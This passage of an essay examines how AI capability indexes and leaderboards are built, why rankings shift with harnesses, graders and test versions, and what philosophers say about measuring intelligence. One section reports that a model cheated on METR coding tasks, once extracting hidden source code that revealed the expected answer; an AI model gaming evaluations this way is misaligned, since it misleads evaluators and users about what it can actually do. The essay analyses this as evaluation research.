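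1 / (1 + e^−3.59) ≈ 0.97

So Fable 5 should score about 97 per cent on ARC-AGI and, by the same calculation, 80 per cent on WeirdML. For a model with an ECI of 140, Epoch predicts 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. Which benchmark is harder therefore depends on the model, even though the two have the same "difficulty".

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores. For the original version, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted the numbers by computer to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Estimating the numbers together makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models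 and benchmarks connect them.

Ho and colleagues described 1,324 scores with only 255 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), so the fit could have been bad. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. That is good for such a simple model, although they had fitted it to the same scores.

Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best estimate. The method still estimates all the numbers together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds other models, even if the model's own scores haven't changed.

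### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Dividing them all by 20 and multiplying every slope by 20 also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch has to fix two scores to get definite numbers, and it chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

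It could have chosen 0 and 1. ARC-AGI's difficulty would then be (145.4 − 130) / 20 = 0.77, and its slope would be 4.2. For GPT-5, the two scales give

0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 4.2 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.966

and either way the predicted score is about 72 per cent.

Like Celsius, the ECI has an arbitrary zero point and unit. Epoch AI also calls the scale linear, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which is also a choice.

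Suppose we use a different scale, on which a model's number doubles whenever its ECI goes up by ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is then 1, GPT-5 is 4, and a model with an ECI of 160 is 8. If U is the model's number and V is the benchmark's difficulty converted in the same way, then

predicted score = Uᵏ / (Uᵏ + Vᵏ)

where k depends on the slope and is about 3 for ARC-AGI. These are exactly the same predictions as before, so no test score could show which scale is right. Yet the two scales give very different pictures of progress. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. On the new scale the leaders' number is multiplied by about 2.6 every year, so progress looks exponential.

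*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same problem for measures of AI progress in general.

On any one benchmark, each extra point on Epoch's scale multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by the same amount. But ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and only about 2.2 on WeirdML, so we can't infer from this how much capability ten points represent in general.

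### Which model is on top?

At the start of September 2026, Epoch's table included these values:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4. The intervals for the last three models overlap almost completely, so the table gives very little reason to rank one above another. Later that month, Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, at 167.

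Astra doesn't lead on everything, even in the table that OpenAI published with it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and the AI company Vellum reproduce parts of that table, which compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
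| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Epoch's formula can't fit the first two rows at once. All its slopes are positive, so a model with a higher ECI should score higher on every benchmark. If Astra has a higher ECI than Fable 5.1, its lower score on Humanity's Last Exam has to be a prediction error. Noise might explain part of the gap, but nearly eight percentage points is a large gap on a test of general knowledge and reasoning if Astra has more of a single ability.

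The indexes don't agree either. Epoch's index ranks Astra first, while the one in the last row of the table ranks it behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes that index, had the two models tied on 9 September, after moving to a newer version of the index.

Newer results also contain reversals. In the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Astra scores 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, behind three other models, which score 65.6, 67.7 and 74.2. At reading charts, Astra scores 71.0 per cent and beats two of those three, which score 44.8 and 64.4. The third, Fable 5.2, scores 73.4. Fable 5.2 also beats Astra on tests of computer use, simulated robotics and office work. Because it scores higher on all of these tests, the two can be ranked on them without an index. However, Anthropic chose which tests to publish.

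A single number can also hide a model's speciality. Epoch says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 more for the cybersecurity index.

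### "Claudiness"

Some of the errors in Epoch's predictions vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

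Burnham looked for such patterns by calculating a second weighted sum, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation the first had missed. This sum gives positive weights to several tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham was wondering how to describe this combination when a colleague told him, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the second sum were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

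This second dimension was on the borderline of statistical significance, barely larger than the sums Burnham got from random data of the same shape. The remaining dimensions were no bigger than noise would produce. Models may still differ in more than two ways, because a skill that only one benchmark tests would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Why do the scores rise together?

Burnham describes two possible explanations for why the scores rise together. In his "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In his "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, and the companies pay for the necessary work.

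The contingent world could produce a general factor. Suppose three companies spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million on coding, and each spends as much on law as on coding. If each score depends only on the money spent on that subject, coding and law scores will correlate perfectly, even though learning to code teaches a model no law. The company's budget causes the correlation, as the buyer's budget does in the example of the houses.

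Compute could have the same effect. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Ho and colleagues compared models in the same family, which share a training method and data but differ in compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39 on their original scale, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is rough because each family had only four models and the families differed considerably.

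Psychologists don't agree on anything that raises g, but AI developers can raise a model's scores on many tests at once by training it on more text with more compute. The scores might rise together because a single general ability improves, or because the model separately learns more chemistry, more law and more programming.

Shared training data could also link the tests, much as overlapping processes did in Thomson's account. Models learn from broadly similar collections of text, and almost every benchmark requires them to understand written instructions. A model that often misreads questions will lose marks in both chemistry and law, even if it knows the subjects well.

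There is some evidence for the deep world. Burnham notes that the first successful large language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also do nearly as well on one programming test in rare computer languages as in common ones. Both findings suggest that models can apply what they learn to tasks their developers never prepared them for.

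Claudiness suggests the opposite. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham calls this "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy investment in specialised training data is stronger evidence. That investment isn't conclusive either, because a company might pay for legal training data to get a legal product sooner and still find that the model improves at other things.

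The truth is probably between the two, with some skills carrying over to many tasks and others to hardly any. In August 2026 Epoch still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

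AI companies could run a better experiment by training one copy of a model further on mathematics alone and another copy on law alone, using the same amount of compute for each. If the mathematics copy improved at law nearly as much as the law copy did, that would support the deep explanation. Psychologists can't do this with people because they can't raise the same person twice.

### Would the factor survive in different machines?

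The general factor describes differences among a population of models. Nearly all of them are large language models, trained in broadly similar ways on overlapping data by companies that want to sell general assistants. The factor could be large because these systems differ mainly in how much training they had.

A different population of AI systems could give a different result. Suppose ten specialised machines take ten tests, and each machine scores 90 on its own test and 10 on the other nine. Every pair of tests then correlates at −1/9, or about −0.11, and there is no general factor. Chess computers and AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go, were specialised in this way. Such machines can't get into Epoch's index, because Epoch requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. This rule is sensible for an index of general-purpose models, but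 it excludes most of the systems that wouldn't fit the scale.

A scale that gives each test a single difficulty can't fit both people and many language models. Most people can solve many ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions outside their own field. For several years, the order of difficulty was reversed for many language models, which could answer the science questions but failed the puzzles.

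*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that a general factor in language models' scores shares no cause with g, the general factor in people's scores. It attributes the models' factor to correlations in the training data, limits of the models' design, sensitivity to how questions are worded, and the way models break text into pieces. The paper presents this as a theorem but doesn't show that these causes produce the factor or that nothing else does. The training-data explanation is also hard to separate from the human case, since good schooling can make children's scores correlate too.

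A large general factor doesn't show that any model contains a single ability, for the same reason that g doesn't show this about people. Suppose a company releases a hundred versions of one model that differ only in how many internal connections were randomly deleted. The versions with the most deletions would probably do worst on every test, so factor analysis would find a strong general factor. This would happen whether the original model had one general mechanism or a thousand separate ones.

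## How much do AI rankings depend on the evaluator's choices?

The evaluator who builds an AI index picks the software that connects each model to the tests, decides what counts as success, checks the answer keys, and chooses which tests to include. Each of these choices can change a model's score a lot, but that doesn't always change the ranking. If a choice lowers every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same. The order changes only if a choice helps some models more than others, and by enough to close the gap between their scores.

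### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. The model can't play without a harness, which shows it the game state, passes on its moves and limits how much of the earlier play it can see.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record of the game when it gets too long.

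In July, OpenAI complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again on every turn, and it scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the same games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

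ARC Prize wants to test every model through the same simple interface, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that its customers don't use its models that way. OpenAI benefits from the settings it recommends, but its point is fair, and a shared interface isn't neutral either, since it favours models that write good notes. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

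Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it, like many other outlets, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra is far ahead either way, so the mistake exaggerated the gap without changing the order. If the models had been closer, it could easily have changed the order too.

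ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which we can treat as six competitors:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the harness affected the scores much more than the order. Of the fifteen pairs among the six competitors, eleven keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. For example, "low" starts 17.7 points behind "none" but gains 19.0 points more, so it finishes 1.3 points ahead. Such reversals may be due to chance, because all six scores in the second column are within 3.2 points of one another.

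### Does a cheated run count as a success?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

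Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
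| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger. If the success rate falls by only 10 points each time the tasks double in length, an extra 20 points doubles the horizon twice, making it four times as long. Leaving out Sol's cheated runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

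Here the rule affects Sol's rank as well as its score. Transformer points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, unless they had also gained a lot from cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

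The three rules aren't equally good, though. Someone who wants to hand work to Sol should count a cheated run as a failure, because copying a hidden answer isn't the work they asked for. It's harder to measure what Sol could do without cheating, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The first rule assumes it would have failed all of those tasks, and the third assumes it would have solved them all. If METR caught all the cheating, Sol's score without cheating should be somewhere between the two results.

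Scores also depend on less dramatic choices, such as whether to give partial credit. Artificial Analysis uses a test in which models carry out 657 office tasks across several business programs. Astra scores 68.5 per cent if it gets partial credit for each objective it completes, with no credit for a task in which it breaks a rule. Its score for the same runs is only 41.6 per cent if it gets credit just for tasks in which it completes every objective without breaking a rule.

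### Mistakes in the test

Evaluators sometimes find that they have marked correct answers as wrong. Epoch AI has had to correct FrontierMath, and OpenAI has audited SWE-bench for faulty problems. Artificial Analysis has made several repairs to the tests in its index. In September, it corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of a test on long documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also raised a time limit in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because correct but slow code had failed under the old limit.

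Errors that affect all models alike lower the scores without changing the order much. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong at random, a model that solves 90 per cent of the problems will score about 81, and one that solves 80 per cent will score about 72. A time limit can change the order because it can affect some models more than others. The limit for SciCode rose from 60 seconds to 300, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology page. Suppose model A writes 80 correct programs, ten of which take two minutes to run, and model B writes 75 correct programs that all run in under a minute. B wins by 75 to 70 under the old limit, and A wins by 80 to 75 under the new one.

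The same page reproduces instructions, originally from OpenAI, for an AI grader that checks mathematics answers. Artificial Analysis used them for a competition test that it no longer reports. Under these instructions, the grader should not accept 3245/5 as equivalent to 649, because showing that the two are equal takes more than a trivial simplification. A model that reasoned correctly but left its answer as a fraction could therefore lose the mark.

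However, changing the grader can have little effect. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis replaced the three AI models that graded three of its tests with a single newer model, chosen for its agreement with human judgement. It also updated a customer-service test whose grader had made errors. Most scores on its index changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a rise of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

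### When an index changes its tests

Artificial Analysis also revises what its index contains. Developers' models eventually do so well on a test that it no longer separates them, and developers can train on questions that are public. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20 per cent of the index in version 4.1 and 45 per cent in version 4.3. The weights of the four categories changed three times during 2026:

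| Version | Agent or office work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first and last rows look the same, but all nine tests in version 5.0 have been added or changed since January.

These revisions did change the order of leading models. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, and the table that OpenAI published with Astra gives the other two scores in the first column:

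| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |

All three scores dropped because the tests got harder, but Astra's dropped least. It went from last of the three to joint first without any change to the models. Part of the reason is that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on two of the new tests, by 7.0 points on questions about long professional documents and by 7.1 points on tasks in a computer terminal. Each test counts for 10 per cent of the index, so together they gave Astra an advantage of about 1.4 points over Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better on long office projects and on SciCode. Artificial Analysis also leaves cost out of the index. If it counted cost, Astra would rank above Fable 5.1, because it cost an average of $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

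A similar change happened the previous winter. The website Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 73 on version 3.0, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. When version 4.0 was released, The Decoder reported scores of 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro, which put Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who saw only GPT-5.2's drop from 73 to 50 might have thought that AI was getting worse.

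Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of AI model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. In his breakdown by category, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for office work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, which average 26.05. With September's weights, the same scores would give 28.1. This two-point difference comes only from the weights and is as large as the gap between first and third place in the last column of the table above.

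### Otto's notebook

These cases could mean that evaluators keep measuring the wrong thing. On one philosophical view, a model by itself has no intelligence to measure. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argues that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context.

A disposition is a tendency that something has even when it isn't showing it. A glass, for example, is fragile before anyone drops it. Barack and Jaegle ask what has the disposition to light a bulb when someone screws one in. A battery, a wire or a socket can't do it alone, but the three can when connected. If we say that the battery has the disposition and then find that it can't light a bulb, we have picked out the wrong thing.

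Barack and Jaegle apply this test to three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is in Manhattan without help. He takes wrong turns, but the regular street grid eventually gets him to the museum. Notto, who has a notebook with directions, gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his car. None of the three can navigate alone, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that the navigator is the person plus the notebook or the street grid.

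One objection is that something can be necessary without being part of the system, as carbon dioxide is for a plant making oxygen. Barack and Jaegle call this problem "profound" and suggest counting something as part of the intelligent system only if the agent needs it for some kinds of task and not for others. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so it doesn't count, but he needs the street grid only to find his way, so the grid could count.

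Under this rule, oddly, water would be part of the thing that can swim, because a swimmer needs water to swim but not to do arithmetic. It seems more natural to say that the swimmer has the ability and needs water to use it. Barack and Jaegle don't claim that their conditions are necessary or sufficient, and the choice between these descriptions hardly matters for ranking. If two people race in the same pool, the same person wins whether we attribute the ability to the swimmer alone or to the swimmer and the water together.

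Their view fits AI testing quite well, because a language model with no harness can't see the game or make a move. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore always depend partly on the harness. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes the results jointly to the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

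### Does the context rule out comparison?

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is "incommensurable", that comparing agents across contexts is ill-posed, and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. They compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. Fred is much more skilled than his rivals, but George's factory makes better tools. George would beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but lose to him on a test of the skills that Fred's world required.

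But they do think intelligence comes in degrees. On their view, Otto is more intelligent with a notebook than without one because he reaches his destination more often. This claim depends on a measure, such as the number of successful trips in a given period, and on a context, which here includes Manhattan. They also accept benchmark comparisons if the context is the same for every agent. They take the winner to be better at that set of tasks in that context, and think extending the result to other tasks requires evidence.

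So their argument requires an evaluator to state the context and the measure, but it still allows comparison. They even allow the claim that one agent in one context does better at a task than another agent in a different context. They rule out only "more intelligent" with no task or context in mind. This requirement is easy to meet in practice. ARC Prize, for example, only has to add "with the standard harness" when it says that Astra beats Sol.

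It is harder to decide how much of the context to state. If every detail counted, Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening would be different systems, and no one could compare them. Barack and Jaegle compare the problem to curve fitting. Just as m and b stay fixed in y = mx + b while x varies, some features define a context while others can change within it. They decline to say which features are which, so an evaluator still has to decide whether a new harness is a new context or just a detail.

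They are also too dismissive of human testing. They say that IQ tests have little power to predict anything beyond standardised tests in academic settings. Even the lower estimate of the correlation between IQ scores and job performance, 0.31, is hard to reconcile with that claim. Researchers can check whether a result carries over from one context to another.

### Rankings that survived a new test

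Researchers have checked this most directly for image-recognition programs. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the standard test for years, so developers might have tuned their programs to its pictures. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues reported building new test sets by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs scored markedly lower on the new photographs but ranked in nearly the same order, and the better programs tended to lose less.

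Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt made a much bigger change. They built a collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, with different categories and less reliable labels, and trained well-known program designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though their accuracy again differed. This is stronger evidence than results from a new set of similar photographs, because it shows that an ordering can carry over to different material. However, it applies to designs retrained for each collection, not to a finished program moved from one job to another.

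Rankings of language models are less consistent, often differing from one benchmark to another. Zhang and Hardt, this time with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, suspected that this was partly because models had been prepared unequally for the tests. Similarly, if only some students have practised on past papers, an exam may measure practice more than ability. In a 2025 paper, they gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely than when they tested the models as released.

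This counts against the idea that each ranking is valid only in its own context, because equalizing one part of the context, the models' preparation, removed much of the disagreement. But the evaluator chooses whether to prepare the models equally, and doing so suits some purposes better than others. A company that plans to train a model further should want to know how the models compare after training. Someone who will use a chatbot without further training should prefer the ranking of the models as released, even if it carries over less well to other tasks.

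A ranking is also more likely to stay the same under a different test when the gaps between models are large, and at the top of the leaderboards they are often small. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), lists ratings from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. On the Elo scale, a 22-point lead means that Anthropic's model should win about 53 per cent of its contests with OpenAI's. A slightly different mix of questions or judges could reorder all four. DeepSeek's best model, at 1,424, should lose to Anthropic's about 61 per cent of the time, so putting it ahead would take a larger change in the test.

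## Is it enough that a ranking predicts performance?

When Salaudeen and Hardt retrained well-known image-recognition designs on pictures chosen to be unlike ImageNet's, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. An engineer who picked the top design from the old ranking would have chosen well for the new pictures, regardless of her views on machine intelligence.

Instrumentalists think a ranking should be judged by how well it predicts performance. Any ranking fits the scores used to make it, so that fit is very weak evidence that the ranking is useful. A useful ranking also predicts other results, such as how the systems will do on next month's test or in office work. An instrumentalist can check these predictions without a theory of intelligence and without deciding whether rankings exist outside anyone's mind.

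This reply is also a problem for anti-realists. Suppose a ranking correctly predicts which of two systems will do better on a new task four times out of five, while an alphabetical ranking is right half the time. People made up both rankings but not the new results, so something about the systems must explain why the first ranking predicts better.

### Is intelligence like strength?

Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, says that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, and has a better grip. He can say "stronger" instead of listing all these claims because they will probably be true or false together. He isn't claiming that there is an essence of strength.

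Tyson would beat the grandmother in every contest, so he ranks higher however we weight them. Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger are harder to compare, because Tyson might win at boxing while Schwarzenegger lifts more. Alexander thinks the concept of strength is too imprecise to give an objective answer here. Similarly, he is happy to say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but not that he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

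Alexander also grants that people could fairly call "strength" a worthless concept if arm strength didn't correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights. He thinks intelligence passes the same test. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strengths of people's two hands.

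If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the chance that the better of two random people at maths is also the better at verbal questions is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.72 this is about 76 per cent. With 0.185, the average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found within animal species, it is only 56 per cent, barely better than chance. So the degree to which Alexander's condition is met depends on who is being compared. The word "intelligent" could be useful for comparing students but nearly useless for comparing one pigeon with another.

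Even among people, the word "intelligence" has limits. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That puts him in about the top 1 per cent, but many people reach that score without being exceptional at chess.

Alexander thinks the correlations arise because age and hormones affect all of someone's muscles, while schooling, nutrition and brain size may affect many mental skills. But some of these causes would make scores rise together even if people had no single general ability, just as a buyer's bigger budget makes the features of a house improve together. His defence of the word "intelligence" is therefore compatible with the view that several things underlie it.

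He also argues from the history of AI. For years, he says, sophisticated researchers dismissed "intelligence" as a mirage and tried to build in expert knowledge of language or vision. OpenAI instead trained large general networks on more data, which worked much better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this pattern the "Bitter Lesson". This success is some evidence that thinking in terms of general intelligence was fruitful, though an engineer could also have tried bigger networks without any view about intelligence.

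### Does "because it is intelligent" explain anything?

In the forum post *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu argues that the word "intelligence" often has no predictive content, and suggests deleting it from sentences to see what changes. For example, the claim that an AI will use its "superhuman intelligence" to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world seems to mean no more than the claim that it will take over by inventing nanotechnology. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" makes no difference either.

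One commenter compared "intelligent" with "fast". If someone says a cheetah won a race because it is fast, we learn that it didn't win because it had a head start or because its rivals weren't trying. Similarly, if someone says a general won because he was intelligent, we learn that he didn't win because he had a much larger army.

Another commenter asked how anyone could tell intelligence from luck. Of generals who win half of their even battles, one in sixteen will win four in a row. Suppose that skilled generals always win and all others win half the time. If half of all generals are skilled, someone who has won four in a row is skilled with a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If only one general in a hundred is skilled, the probability is

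0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/16) ≈ 14 per cent

His chance of winning his fifth battle is 97 per cent in the first case and only 57 per cent in the second. Calling him skilled is therefore a forecast that can turn out to be wrong. XiXiDu has a point about people who call an AI superintelligent without saying what else they expect it to do, but the complaint is about how they use the word.

### Are predictive patterns real?

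Some philosophers think that an instrumentalist who accepts that a ranking predicts performance has already conceded that the ranking is real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is real if it lets people describe or predict something more efficiently than by listing every detail.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. A group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone could predict the grid after 100 steps by working out every cell at every step, or by calculating that the glider will have moved 25 squares. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but anyone who ignored gliders would do far more work to make the same prediction.

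The website Geometry Matters illustrates the idea with six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. Each file is 65 kilobytes uncompressed. A computer can compress the cleanest to 1 kilobyte, because a short rule describes the whole board, but it can't shrink the noisiest at all. The compressed sizes of the other four rise steadily with the noise, so a pattern can be more or less present. On this account, a pattern is there if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

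The same calculation works for a ranking. Suppose 20 chess players play 1,000 games with no draws. Listing the winners takes 1,000 bits, one for each game. If the ratings give the favourite an 80 per cent chance in every game, and favourites do win 80 per cent of the time, a good code can record the results in about 722 bits. The ratings might take another 200 bits, 10 for each player. The total is 922 bits, fewer than the list takes, so the ratings capture a real pattern. Random ratings would add 200 bits without shortening the record of the results.

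Patterns can also arise by chance. For example, last year's five best AI models might all have had names with an even number of letters. According to McAllister, Dennett proposed two tests for separating real patterns from spurious ones: whether the description is economical, and whether the pattern is projectable, meaning that it continues in new cases. The rule about letters would probably fail the second test when more good models were released.

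If Dennett is right, a predictive ranking doesn't exist only in the mind. But most intelligence realists want more than this, because a ranking can be real in his sense without a capacity inside anyone that causes the scores. An index of share prices could be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and so could two AI indexes that disagree about which model is best, as long as each forecasts results reasonably well. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, with one simpler and the other more accurate.

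The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took a more cautious position, called constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims for theories that are right about everything people can observe, and that accepting a theory means believing it meets this aim. Unlike some earlier instrumentalists, he thought that claims about unobservable things are literally true or false, but he held that scientists can accept a theory while suspending judgement about those claims.

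A psychologist who followed van Fraassen could use IQ scores to forecast exam results while remaining neutral about whether g exists. A follower of Dennett would use the scores in the same way, but would call the pattern in them real and think there was little more to ask. The first psychologist would think there was a further fact about g that her work doesn't require her to know.

### How to score a forecast

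To find out which of two rankings predicts better, we need to turn each into probabilities and compare these with what happens. We can calculate the probabilities from ratings with a formula such as Epoch's S-shaped curve, but an order alone doesn't show how likely the better system is to succeed.

Suppose that two rankings, each with its own formula, give these chances that a system will succeed at three new tasks:

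| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.50 |
| Second ranking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.38 |
| Result | Success | Success | Failure | |

The log score adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a forecast gave to what actually happened. The system failed at the third task, to which the first ranking gave a 60 per cent chance of success and therefore a 40 per cent chance of failure:

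ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 + ln 0.4 ≈ −1.50

ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.7 ≈ −1.38

A score closer to zero is better, so the second ranking did better overall. The first assigned higher probabilities to the two successes, but its worse score on the failure outweighed that advantage.

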